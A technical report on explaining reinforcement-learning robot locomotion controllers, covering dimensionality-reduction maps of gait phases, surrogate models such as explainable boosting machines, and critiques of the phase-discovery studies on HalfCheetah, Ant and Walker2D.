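# Explaining reinforcement-learning robot controllers: latent-space projection, symbolic abstraction and the lack of standard benchmarks

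## Learned robot controllers and what it means to explain one

A learned robot controller is a function that turns a robot's current sensor readings into commands for its motors. A training program finds the function by trial and error, usually in simulation. The function is almost always a neural network, which consists of several layers of simple arithmetic whose result depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Even if the robot walks well, a reader can learn almost nothing from the weights about why a given knee bends at a given moment.

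The field of explainable reinforcement learning works on this problem. Most of its methods for robots belong to two families. Projection methods map the many numbers that enter, pass through or leave the network to a few, usually two, so that a person can see the controller's behaviour as a picture. Symbolic methods restate the behaviour in a readable form, such as a decision tree, a formula or a set of rules.

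### The control loop

Reinforcement learning is training against a score. At each control step the robot's sensors supply an *observation*, a list of numbers. The *policy* maps the observation to an *action*, another list of numbers, and in robotics "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. The robot moves, and the training program computes a *reward*, a single number that rates what just happened. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

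$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the policy earns a higher return on average. Engineers write the reward; nobody writes the motion.

This report uses "observation" where textbooks use *state*. The state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings, which a real robot never has. For instance, it can measure its own joint angles but not its exact position in the room. Many papers still write "state", or the letter s, for whatever the network receives.

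HalfCheetah, for example, is a standard test problem in which the policy controls a two-dimensional runner with a torso, a front leg and a back leg. The runner exists only in simulation. In the Farama Foundation's specification, *Half Cheetah*, the observation has 17 numbers: the torso's height and pitch, six joint angles, and nine velocities. The action is a set of six torques, one for the thigh, shin and foot of each leg, each between −1 and 1. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a tenth of the sum of the squared torques. The policy acts 20 times per simulated second, and a run always lasts 1,000 steps.

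Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, trained a HalfCheetah policy to an average return of 9,668. That is about 9.7 per step, and the torque penalty is at most 0.6 per step, so the cheetah must be running at roughly 10 metres per second. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 72,000 weights, which is tiny for a modern neural network but still far too many numbers for a person to read.

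Controllers for physical robots take a similar list of inputs, plus an instruction. The humanoid policy in *GaitSpan* (2026) receives the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the commanded velocity, every joint's angle and velocity, its own previous action, and a clock signal that repeats with the stride. In *HuMBLE* (2026), one small network produces new joint commands 50 times a second on every robot tested, including Boston Dynamics machines.

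Those commands are usually target angles, and a faster low-level loop turns them into torques. The loop is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and it acts on each joint like a spring with a damper:

$$\tau = K_p(\hat{q} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the target angle from the network, $q$ the actual angle, $\dot{q}$ the joint's velocity and $\tau$ the torque. The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the stiffness and the damping. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026), the quadruped's policy runs at 50 Hz and the PD loop at 1,000 Hz. The low-level loop on the jumping bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) runs at 8,000 Hz.

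Some designs skip the PD loop and let the network command torques directly, as in HalfCheetah. This is harder to do on a physical robot. In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025), a policy that issued torques at 200 Hz caused too much vibration for use on the robot until the researchers added a feedback correction at 40,000 Hz between the network's outputs.

The Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with three motors per leg, serves here as the physical counterpart to HalfCheetah. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) trained A1 policies for walking, trotting, pacing and bounding. Each policy outputs twelve target joint angles 50 times a second. Training one gait took 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel and about 205 hours of simulated time, or some 37 million control steps. They tested the policies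 in simulation too. With their position and velocity gains of 20 and 0.5, a target 0.1 radians away from a motionless joint produces a torque of 2 newton-metres.

The joint may never reach the target that the A1 network outputs, because the leg is carrying weight or the next target arrives first. Explaining why the network set a target therefore does not fully explain why the leg moved as it did.

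### Why tools for classifiers and game players fit badly

Researchers developed many of the best-known explanation tools for networks that label images or play video games. Controlling a walking robot differs from both tasks in ways that stop these tools from working.

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the regions with the most effect on a network's output. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods for ranking the inputs behind a single decision produce saliency maps. HalfCheetah's input is not an image but a list of 17 numbers for heights, angles and speeds. A program can still rank them, but the result is a bar chart with labels like "back shin angular velocity", which a viewer cannot check at a glance like a highlighted ball in a game. In an earlier survey with the same title, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) judged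 even the conclusions that people drew from saliency maps highly subjective.

Continuous actions cause more trouble. A video game offers a handful of buttons, so a program can compare the expected returns of the best and worst buttons and flag the moments where the gap is large. HalfCheetah has six continuous torques, and even ten settings per joint would give a million combinations. The A1's twelve joints would give a trillion. Continuous actions also change what counts as an accurate copy of the policy. A copy of a game-playing policy only has to pick the same button, but a copy of the A1 policy has to match twelve real numbers closely, and the acceptable error depends on whether a foot is about to land.

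A robot controller also has to deal with feedback, because each of its actions changes its next observation, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. Dao and Fern point out that small differences quickly grow into large ones in legged robots, and that even identical actions can lead to different paths on real hardware. Small errors at every step in a description of the policy can therefore add up to a large error in predicting where the robot will be two seconds later.

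Finally, one instant of a gait means little by itself. DeFazio and Zhang (2021) give an example in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs lift alternately. When all four feet are on the ground, the posture does not show which pair should lift next, because that depends on which pair was last in the air. They therefore added to the policy's input a two-state memory that records the last pair. The clock signal in *GaitSpan* serves a related purpose.

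With such inputs, the current observation does determine the action, so an explanation of a single step can be accurate and still leave out most of what a person wanted to know. For example, "The hip target rose because the memory input was 1" is true but doesn't relate the change to landing, balance or push-off. This is Yasui and colleagues' main objection to explaining a gait one step at a time.

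### What an explanation can be about

Researchers can explain a trained network afterwards (*post-hoc* explanation) or train a policy that is readable from the start (*intrinsic* explanation). The intrinsic approach has the advantage that people read the same policy that runs on the robot, but it is hard to apply to locomotion. The usual training algorithms adjust a policy's weights along a gradient, the direction in which the return rises, and an ordinary decision tree has no such gradient because its output jumps when an input crosses a threshold. Acero and Li give this as their reason for training networks first and translating them later. Smoothed trees do allow gradients, but Milani and colleagues note that converting one back into a plain tree reduces performance.

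Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one action, such as the front-left hip target just before a stumble. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, for example by showing how that hip's target varies with foot height across everything the robot does.

Saulières's survey provides the current taxonomy, which classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. It divides what they explain into three categories, with 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on particular sequences of steps. Saulières suspects that the field inherited this imbalance from work on classifiers, where there are no sequences to explain. The imbalance is awkward for walking robots because the natural unit of a gait is a stride, which is a sequence. The survey covers papers only up to 2024, so the proportions may have shifted since.

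Saulières sorts the whole-policy methods by how they explain, into readable policies, summaries of behaviour, readable versions of the environment, and visual analysis. Readable policies are the largest group; 54 of these works learn the policy directly in readable form, and 34 translate a finished network. Visual analysis includes work on latent spaces, the spaces of a network's internal values, but the examples under that heading concern one type of network best known for playing Atari games.

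The book *Explainable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Roth, Manocha and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by twelve attributes, including the audience. Researchers have not agreed on a classification scheme, and they may mean quite different things by "interpretable" in different papers.

### Surrogates, and two ways to judge them

The most common way to translate a network is to fit a *surrogate*. Researchers run the original policy, called the *expert* here, and record many pairs of observation and action. They then fit a simpler model that predicts the action from the observation, and read that model instead. When the aim is to reproduce the expert's actions, this procedure is called *distillation*.

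A decision tree is the most familiar surrogate. It is a flowchart of threshold tests, such as whether the torso is below a certain height and, if so, whether it is pitching forward faster than a certain speed. Each path ends in a leaf that holds the output. The full tree explains the policy, and the path followed in a given state explains the action taken there. The weakness for robots is that each leaf in an ordinary tree holds a single fixed value, so representing a smoothly varying torque takes a great many leaves.

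The explainable boosting machine (EBM) handles smooth outputs better. It models each component of the action as a sum:

$$a = \sum_i f_i(s_i) + b$$

Here $a$ is one output, such as the torque on the front foot, $s_i$ is the i-th input, $b$ is a constant, and each $f_i$ is a curve built from many small decision trees during fitting. To explain a single action, a reader looks up each input on its curve and reads off its contribution. If the constant is 0.1, the current torso height contributes +0.3, the front thigh angle contributes −0.2, and the other inputs contribute nothing, the torque is 0.2. To understand the whole policy, the reader looks at all the curves. HalfCheetah needs 17 for each of six torques, or 102 in all, which is a lot to read but still feasible.

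Because this form of the model sums a separate term for each input, the contribution of the thigh angle cannot depend on whether the leg is in the air or on the ground. Acero and Li use a version that adds terms $f_{i,j}(s_i, s_j)$ for pairs of inputs, which a reader can plot as coloured maps. This version captures more but is harder to read, since 17 inputs make 136 possible pairs for each torque.

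A surrogate can be judged by its fidelity and its closed-loop performance. *Fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the expert's on the same observations. It is often measured by R-squared, the share of the variation in the expert's actions that the surrogate reproduces. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *Closed-loop performance* is the reward the surrogate earns when it controls the robot itself, so that its mistakes affect what it observes next.

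Higher fidelity does not always mean better control, as Acero and Li's walking policies show. They compared an EBM with a gradient boosting machine, a model that sums many small decision trees without keeping the inputs separate. The EBM had the higher fidelity, with an R-squared of 0.979 against 0.971, but the gradient boosting machine was the one that beat the original network's reward by more than 10% when it controlled the robot by itself. Short formulas fitted to the same walking policy reached an R-squared of 0.68, but the robot could not keep up its gait under them for more than a couple of cycles.

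A surrogate that outperforms its expert network is useful to someone who plans to run it on the robot in place of the network. But the two are evidently not computing the same thing, so the surrogate may be a poor guide to how the network works. As Milani and colleagues point out, such an explanation describes the approximation, not the original policy. The right test for a surrogate therefore depends on whether it or the network will control the robot.

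### Who would use an explanation

Engineers need explanations for debugging. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports on a video of a Unitree H1 humanoid flailing out of control. Its operator, Cix Liv, blamed human error, saying the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. No one has independently verified the clip. If the diagnosis is right, an explanation should expose this kind of fault. An engineer who could see which inputs determined the joint targets might add suspended robots to the training data, or block the policy from starting until the feet carry weight.

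*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It gives the fullest list of what people outside the development team need, and names five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

A certifier wants evidence before the robot ships. The lowest level of the draft standard calls for documents showing how the maker tested the system, and higher levels may call for source code and details of the training data. A readable surrogate could add information that test records lack. For example, Acero and Li suggest using one to find the observation value at which a joint command would exceed a given limit. According to the European Parliament's summary of the EU Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine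 learning. A walking controller does not automatically count as a safety component.

Accident investigators work backwards from one event, and Winfield and colleagues consider something like an aircraft's flight recorder essential for them. With a log of every observation and a copy of the weights, an investigator can recompute exactly what a memoryless network commanded at each step, but still won't know why. An EBM can break the command that led to the accident into contributions from its inputs. To rely on that breakdown, the investigator needs to know that the surrogate matched the network at that step, which a high average R-squared does not guarantee. Lawyers and expert witnesses then have to interpret the investigators' conclusions.

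People who live or work beside a robot mostly want to predict what it will do. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot why it did something, or what it would do if they fell down. That person could not use twelve joint targets every 20 milliseconds as an answer, however accurately a surrogate model reproduced them. Remote supervisors are in a similar position. The EU Machinery Regulation entitles the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to "a complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" of it, and to alerts when danger is near. This requirement covers what the machine is doing and where, but not why its controller commanded the motion.

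## Mapping a controller's movements into two dimensions

To map a controller's movements, researchers run the robot and save a list of numbers at every control step. The numbers can be observations, actions or *activations*, the values of the network's internal units as it computes an action. A projection then turns each list into a two-dimensional point, keeping similar steps close together as far as possible. Walking and running repeat the same movements, so the points of a regular gait should form a loop. A person can divide the loop into sections and check what the robot is doing in each.

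The usual projections are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Each preserves some features of the data and loses or distorts others, which limits what a reader can conclude from the plot.

### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. It plots each point by its position along the two:

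$$z = W^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

Here $x$ is an observation, $\bar{x}$ is the average observation, and the columns of $W$ are the two directions. On a map of HalfCheetah, each axis is a weighted sum of the 17 inputs, and a reader can look up the weights. PCA can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two points far apart on the map are also far apart in the original data, but two points that overlap may still differ a lot in the 15 directions that PCA dropped. Joint speeds usually cover a wider numerical range than joint angles, so they dominate the axes unless the researchers rescale the inputs first. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) notes that PCA shows the large-scale arrangement of the data and tends to miss fine detail.

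t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) has the opposite priorities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it works. For each point $i$, the program calculates how strongly every other point $j$ counts as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The program adjusts the radius $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity. The program then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and rescales the result to get one value, $p_{ij}$, for each pair. On the flat map it computes a matching value $q_{ij}$, proportional to $1/(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)$, where $y_i$ is the position of point $i$. Finally it moves the points around to reduce the mismatch:

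$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Close neighbours have a large $p_{ij}$, so separating them on the map greatly increases the loss. A distant pair has a $p_{ij}$ near zero, so its own term in the loss stays near zero wherever the two points land. t-SNE therefore keeps neighbourhoods together, but the distances between groups on the map carry little information. The adjustable radius also evens out differences in density, so the size of a cluster can be misleading, as *DR-SNE* (2026) points out.

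Even the gaps between clusters are unreliable. Bergam and colleagues use the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the formula for $p_{j|i}$, the constant multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within each of two groups and 9 between them. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the groups are barely distinct, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters. The proof lets the altered data have almost as many dimensions as points, far more than HalfCheetah's 17, so it describes a worst case. In their experiments, points far from all the others often ended up inside ordinary clusters. This is a more practical worry for robotics, because such a point in a recording of a robot could be a stumble.

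Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. Each link has a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. UMAP then looks for a flat arrangement whose own weights, $v_{ij} = 1/(1 + \|z_i - z_j\|^2)$, match these as closely as possible. To find it, the program moves the points so as to make this sum small:

$$-\sum_{i,j} \Big( w_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log (1 - v_{ij}) \Big)$$

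The first term pulls strongly linked points together, and the second pushes weakly linked points apart. UMAP shares t-SNE's main weakness. In both, the relative positions of clusters are largely arbitrary, according to *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), and clusters that look close may be far apart in the original data.

*How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) lists stretching, compression, gluing and tearing as distortions that a projection can introduce. Gluing and tearing do the most harm to a map of a gait. Gluing puts unrelated moments in the same place, such as a body rising and falling through the same height. Tearing breaks a continuous movement into pieces. *FUnc-SNE* compares the way neighbour-based methods break up continuous shapes to dry soil cracking. A gap between two clusters on a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence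 of a gap in the movement.

### From Atari players to a running cheetah

This kind of analysis began with networks that play video games. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of an Atari-playing network for 120,000 game states. They reduced these activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and mapped the result with t-SNE, as the network's developers had done on a smaller scale in 2015. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, one region of the map held states in which the network was digging a tunnel through the wall, and another held states after the tunnel was open. They also clustered the points using a method that considered the moments just before and after each one. They chose among the candidate groupings partly by how predictable the transitions between groups were, and none of 10,000 random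 groupings scored better than their choice.

Yasui and colleagues applied the idea to the HalfCheetah policy. They write that the Atari clustering did not explicitly consider transitions over time, although the longer version of *Graying the black box* did. The more important difference is in what they mapped. Their points are observations, not activations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy for five episodes of 1,000 control steps and record the observation and action at each step. This gives 5,000 points, or 250 seconds of simulated running.
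2. Place the observations on a plane with UMAP, using 15 neighbours per point.
3. Group the points on the plane with Ward's method. It starts with every point in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Stopping at different moments gives any number of groups, K, from 2 to 20.
4. For each K, count how often each group follows each other group, and keep the K with the most predictable transitions. The result was K = 10.
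5. Fit a separate EBM, the additive model introduced earlier, to the observations and actions in each group.

The researchers call the groups phases and number them from 0 to 9. Images of the cheetah suggest what each phase means. In phase 0 the cheetah is in the air with its legs stretched out. The front leg lands in phase 1, the rear leg pulls in during phases 2 and 3, the body leans back in phase 4, and the cheetah leaves the ground again in phase 5. From there it often returns directly to phase 0, completing a short cycle of six phases. At other times it leans further back and enters phase 6, lands on the rear leg or both legs in phase 7, and rises through phases 8 and 9 before returning to phase 0, completing a long cycle of ten phases.

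The EBMs rank the inputs separately for each phase. Torso height and thigh angles matter most in phase 0, when the cheetah is about to land. In phase 4, the speed at which the body pitches mainly affects the torque on the front shin. R-squared is 0.90 in phase 5 but only 0.61 in phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground. Yasui and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in phase 1 to the EBM's smooth curves, which cannot follow the sharp changes at impact. They argue that the ranking of inputs can be right even if the predicted torques are not. That is possible, but the phase 1 model leaves 39% of the variation in the torques unexplained, and its ranking could miss an input that matters only at impact.

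Step 3 also deserves caution. The clustering runs on the flat map, so any tear that UMAP introduces can become a boundary between phases.

### Transition entropy, worked by hand

The measure used to choose K is the *transition entropy*. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of steps in phase $i$ that phase $j$ follows, the entropy of phase $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}$$

in units called nats. It is 0 when the next phase is certain and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when two next phases are equally likely. The score for the whole map is the average of the $H_i$, weighted by how many steps each phase contains.

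In the table of transitions that Yasui and colleagues published, phase 5 is the least predictable. It has 545 recorded transitions:

| Next phase | Count | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 0.506 | 0.345 |
| 6 | 244 | 0.448 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.040 | 0.130 |
| 5 (no change) | 2 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The last column adds up to about 0.87 nats, with 0.70 from the two main branches and the rest from the 25 rare transitions. From phase 7, by contrast, the cheetah moved to phase 8 in 250 of 251 cases. The common transition contributes 0.004 nats and the single exception 0.022, for a total of about 0.03.

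Averaged over all ten phases, the entropy is about 0.42 nats, equivalent to choosing among 1.5 equally likely phases, since $e^{0.42} \approx 1.5$. If all ten phases were equally likely to come next, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, so the order of the phases is far from random.

Phase 0 has an entropy of 0.80, nearly as high as phase 5, even though 74% of its transitions lead to phase 1. In another 18%, the cheetah stays in phase 0 for one more step, and it sometimes jumps ahead to phase 6 or 7. The entropy formula counts staying in phase 0 as another destination, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly longer flight than usual from a change of gait.

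The formula also accounts for only one step of history. If the cheetah strictly alternated between short and long cycles, phase 5 would still have an entropy near 0.69, even though the next cycle could be predicted perfectly from the previous one. The gait would be a single regular pattern of 16 phases with no branching. Counting transitions separately after short and long cycles would show whether the cheetah alternates this way, but the published table does not separate them.

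### What happens at the branch

To find out why phase 5 sometimes leads to phase 0 and sometimes to phase 6, Yasui and colleagues divided the moments in phase 5 by what came next and fitted an EBM to each set. Both models relied on the body's pitch angle and the front thigh angle, mainly to control the rear shin and front foot. Pitch velocity, the speed at which the body tips forward or back, contributed much more in the moments that led to phase 6. The researchers conclude that the policy switches between cycles according to this momentum. They add that an average over the whole run would have hidden the effect, because pitch velocity matters little in the other phases.

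The finding gives an engineer a specific place to look, but it does not show that the controller made a decision. The researchers sorted the moments by outcome, which depends on physics as well as torques. A body that is already tipping backwards quickly may reach phase 6 whatever the network commands. The size of a contribution also depends on how much the input varies, so pitch velocity could score higher only because it covers a wider range in that set.

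An experimenter could use the simulator to test directly why the runner changes cycles, by pausing a run in phase 5 and altering only the pitch velocity that the network receives, leaving the body's actual motion unchanged. If the runner then changed cycles, the cause would be the network's response to that input. If it changed cycles only when the experimenter altered the body's actual motion, the cause would be mechanical.

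### Why the method failed on other robots

Two months later, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) published a follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, in which they tried the original method on two more simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, which moves in three dimensions, and the two-legged Walker2D, which moves in a plane like HalfCheetah. The method did not find consistent phases on either robot, and the researchers identify two causes.

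One limitation is that the map used only observations. Two moments can look alike but lead to different movements, for instance when a small change in posture causes a large change in torque. UMAP places such moments close together, and the clustering merges them.

The other is the entropy score itself, which falls when a phase mostly repeats. Take a robot whose stride lasts 125 control steps, and cut the stride into two halves. Each half lasts 62.5 steps, so at any given step the chance of moving to the other half is only 1.6%. The entropy is

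$$-(0.984 \ln 0.984 + 0.016 \ln 0.016) \approx 0.08$$

This score is much better than the HalfCheetah map's 0.42, but a division into two halves reveals almost nothing about the gait. The score is low only because the robot moves slowly compared with its control rate. Choosing the K with the lowest entropy therefore favours a few large, uninformative phases.

To fix the first problem, the researchers described each moment by its observation, its action, the next observation and the next action. This increased each HalfCheetah point from 17 numbers to 46. A trained HalfCheetah policy and its simulator are both deterministic, so the observation already determines the other 29 numbers. Adding them still changes the distances between points, so moments that look alike but lead to different movements now lie further apart.

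For the second problem they replaced entropy with a score called external concentration:

$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i \,(1 - P_{ii}) \max_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of steps spent in phase $i$, $P_{ii}$ is the probability of staying in it at the next step, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving to phase $j$. A phase scores close to 1 if the robot leaves it immediately and always moves to the same next phase. In the original HalfCheetah table, phase 7 scores 0.996, phase 5 about 0.50, and the whole table roughly 0.81. Since adding phases tends to raise the score, the program rescales both $C_{\text{ext}}$ and K from 0 to 1 and picks the K with the largest difference between them.

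The researchers tested each change separately and together. The figures are averages over ten random seeds:

| What the map uses | How K is chosen | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Lowest entropy | 0.174 | 0.775 | 0.007 |
| Observation only | $C_{\text{ext}}$ | 0.244 | 0.776 | 0.018 |
| Observations and actions, current and next | Lowest entropy | 0.298 | 0.834 | 0.008 |
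| Observations and actions, current and next | $C_{\text{ext}}$ | 0.462 | 0.846 | 0.023 |

Both changes improved the score on Ant. HalfCheetah's score improved modestly, almost entirely because of the longer description of each moment. Walker2D's small gain came mostly from the new way of choosing K, and the standard deviation of its score across seeds, 0.025, was larger than its average score.

Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the second and fourth rows use $C_{\text{ext}}$ both to choose K and to grade the result. Grouping moments by what happens next also makes the next phase easier to predict, even if the groups are not meaningful. The researchers report a separate measure of how consistently the transitions circle the centre of the map in one direction, with 1 as a perfect score. It rose from 0.37 to 0.67 on Ant, from 0.61 to 0.76 on HalfCheetah and from 0.40 to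 0.48 on Walker2D. This evidence is less circular, but it depends on the large-scale layout of a UMAP projection, which is unreliable.

Another drawback of the new score is that it penalises any phase with two common successors, so a map loses points for correctly showing a branch, such as the one at phase 5.

The number of phases is also less certain than the first study implied. Yasui and colleagues reran the original method on HalfCheetah and got 8.0 phases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the first study's ten phases are one plausible division among several. On Walker2D, the new method roughly doubled the average number of phases, from 6.3 to 12.3.

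The Walker2D maps were useful despite the low scores because they showed that the policy had learned to limp, which an engineer could not tell from the return alone. In images taken from successive phases, the robot dragged one leg almost like a rod while the other pulled in, kicked out and landed.

### Step length and Walker2D's low score

The three robots run at different control rates, which affects $C_{\text{ext}}$. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, a control step in that simulation lasts 0.008 seconds by default. A HalfCheetah step lasts 0.05 seconds, more than six times as long.

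If a robot spends an average of $m$ steps in a phase, its chance of leaving at any given step is $1/m$. Both factors in the score are then at most $1/m$, so the phase can score at most $1/m^2$. A 50-millisecond phase lasts one step in HalfCheetah and can score as high as 1. In Walker2D it lasts 6.25 steps, so it can score at most about 0.026 even if the order of the phases is perfect, compared with the reported average of 0.023.

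The limit of 20 phases makes this worse. The researchers do not mention changing the default step length. If they kept it, a one-second stride has 125 Walker2D steps, and dividing it into 20 equal phases still leaves 6.25 steps in each. Walker2D could then hardly have matched HalfCheetah's 0.846, even with a perfectly regular gait.

Much of Walker2D's low score may therefore come from its control rate, although this does not prove that the gait is regular. A fairer comparison would keep only every sixth Walker2D step, or count only phase changes and measure how often the most common successor follows. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation recommends steps of between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds when loading other robot models, and Walker2D's default is just below that range.

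Step length cannot explain Ant's result, because Farama Foundation's *Ant* lists a step of 0.05 seconds, the same as HalfCheetah's. Ant's observation does differ from HalfCheetah's, with 78 of its 105 numbers describing external forces on the body parts. These forces could easily outweigh posture when UMAP measures distances, but the follow-up did not test a map without them.

The control rate may shape the phases on HalfCheetah. Yasui and colleagues note that each phase lasts about one control step, which is also very short for a human viewer, so a short cycle of six phases lasts about six steps. If the stride stays synchronized with the control steps, the recording samples the same six moments in every stride, and these will form six clusters even if the movement between them is perfectly smooth. Saving the simulator's state several times within each control step would show whether the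 gaps between clusters are real.

### Does the network itself contain the phases?

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy "internally acquires a quasi-periodic phase structure", but their maps can't establish this. The first study mapped observations and the second added actions, so both sets of maps describe the movement of the robot and its controller together. Any controller that produces a regular gait might yield similar phases.

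A suitable controller for testing this already exists. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made HalfCheetah run with no neural network and no observations. Each joint simply follows a wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the target angle for joint $i$, $\theta_i$ advances with time, and the other three values set the size, timing and centre of the swing. A PD loop turns the targets into torques. The full version uses one frequency for swing and another for stance. A simpler version with a single frequency did just as well on HalfCheetah, averaging a return of 2,532 against the full version's 2,400. Its return was well below the trained policy's 9,668 but above the 1,770 that PPO, a standard training algorithm, reached in the same comparison.

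The single-frequency controller has a clock, but nothing in it separates landing from push-off. If the method of Yasui and colleagues found eight or ten orderly phases in its movements, those phases would have to come from the body, the ground and the rhythm of the joints. Neither of their studies includes this comparison, though it would be easy to make because observations have the same format whichever controller is running. Activations are harder to compare because their format varies between controllers. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) describes the same difficulty with game-playing networks. Its developers were unsure how to put the activations of several networks on one t-SNE map, so they mapped the game's memory instead.

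Mapping activations is necessary for the stronger claim but not sufficient. The HalfCheetah network has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation. If the observations repeat in a cycle, the activations will too, even in a network with random weights.

Networks with memory are more informative, because their internal state also reflects the past. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, studied one that controlled a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They used PCA to map 128 internal memory values while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. The values traced a smooth, nearly circular loop, whereas the twelve torque commands traced a figure of eight with sharp turns. To measure the difference, the researchers calculated how *tangled* each path was:

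$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\|\dot{x}_t - \dot{x}_{t'}\|^2}{\|x_t - x_{t'}\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of values at time $t$, $\dot{x}_t$ is its rate of change, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result is large if the path passes through nearly the same place twice in different directions. The memory values were less tangled than the torques, so they differed at moments when the torques were nearly the same. When the researchers gave the robot a virtual push, the memory values left the loop and returned to it within one or two strides.

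This is better evidence of internal structure than a map of movements, because it comes from inside the network and includes a disturbance. But the push also moved the body, so the memory values may have returned to their loop only because the robot recovered its gait and the observations became regular again. The researchers compared the memory values with the network's outputs, but not with an untrained network that received the same observations.

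Other evidence suggests that a robot's gait can have clear phases even when its network processes them in much the same way. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network to control a Boston Dynamics Spot in simulation. One was a plain layered network, the same general type as the HalfCheetah policy. The other, SimBa, adds normalisation and shortcut connections between layers. For each network, they computed the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each action changes when each input changes slightly. They also calculated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways the actions respond to the inputs.

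The researchers compared moments with at most one foot on the ground, which they call swing-dominant, with moments when three or four feet were down. In SimBa networks, the effective rank was 1.36 higher during swing-dominant moments. In the plain networks, the difference was only 0.11, although both kinds walked about equally well. Over all moments together, their effective ranks were almost identical, at 9.77 and 9.85.

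A plain network can therefore produce a gait with distinct swing and stance phases while the breadth of its response hardly changes between them. It may still respond differently in each phase, because two tables can have the same effective rank and link different inputs to different joints. Even so, this weakens the inference from phases in the movement to phases in the network.

To make that step for HalfCheetah, researchers would first need labels that do not come from the map, such as which feet are touching the ground. They could then record the 256 activations in each hidden layer and test how well a linear classifier predicts the labels from them. They would also need to repeat the test on the 17 raw inputs and on the activations of a random network of the same size that receives the same observations. The random network is needed because 256 random combinations of the inputs can make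 labels easier to predict without any learning. Researchers would have reason to say that training had created a representation of the phases only if the trained network did clearly better than both.

The network might still not use that representation. To test this, an experimenter could take a moment in phase 5 that normally leads to phase 0, keep the observation unchanged, and replace the part of the activations that distinguishes the two branches with values recorded just before a long cycle. If this sent the runner into phase 6 more often than random changes of the same size did, the network would be using the distinction to control the gait.

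## Finding or building internal dimensions that have a meaning

An experimenter has to locate the part of a network's activations that distinguishes one movement from another before altering it. In most trained policies, its location is unknown. A single hidden unit usually responds to several things, and information about one quantity, such as forward speed, may be spread over many units.

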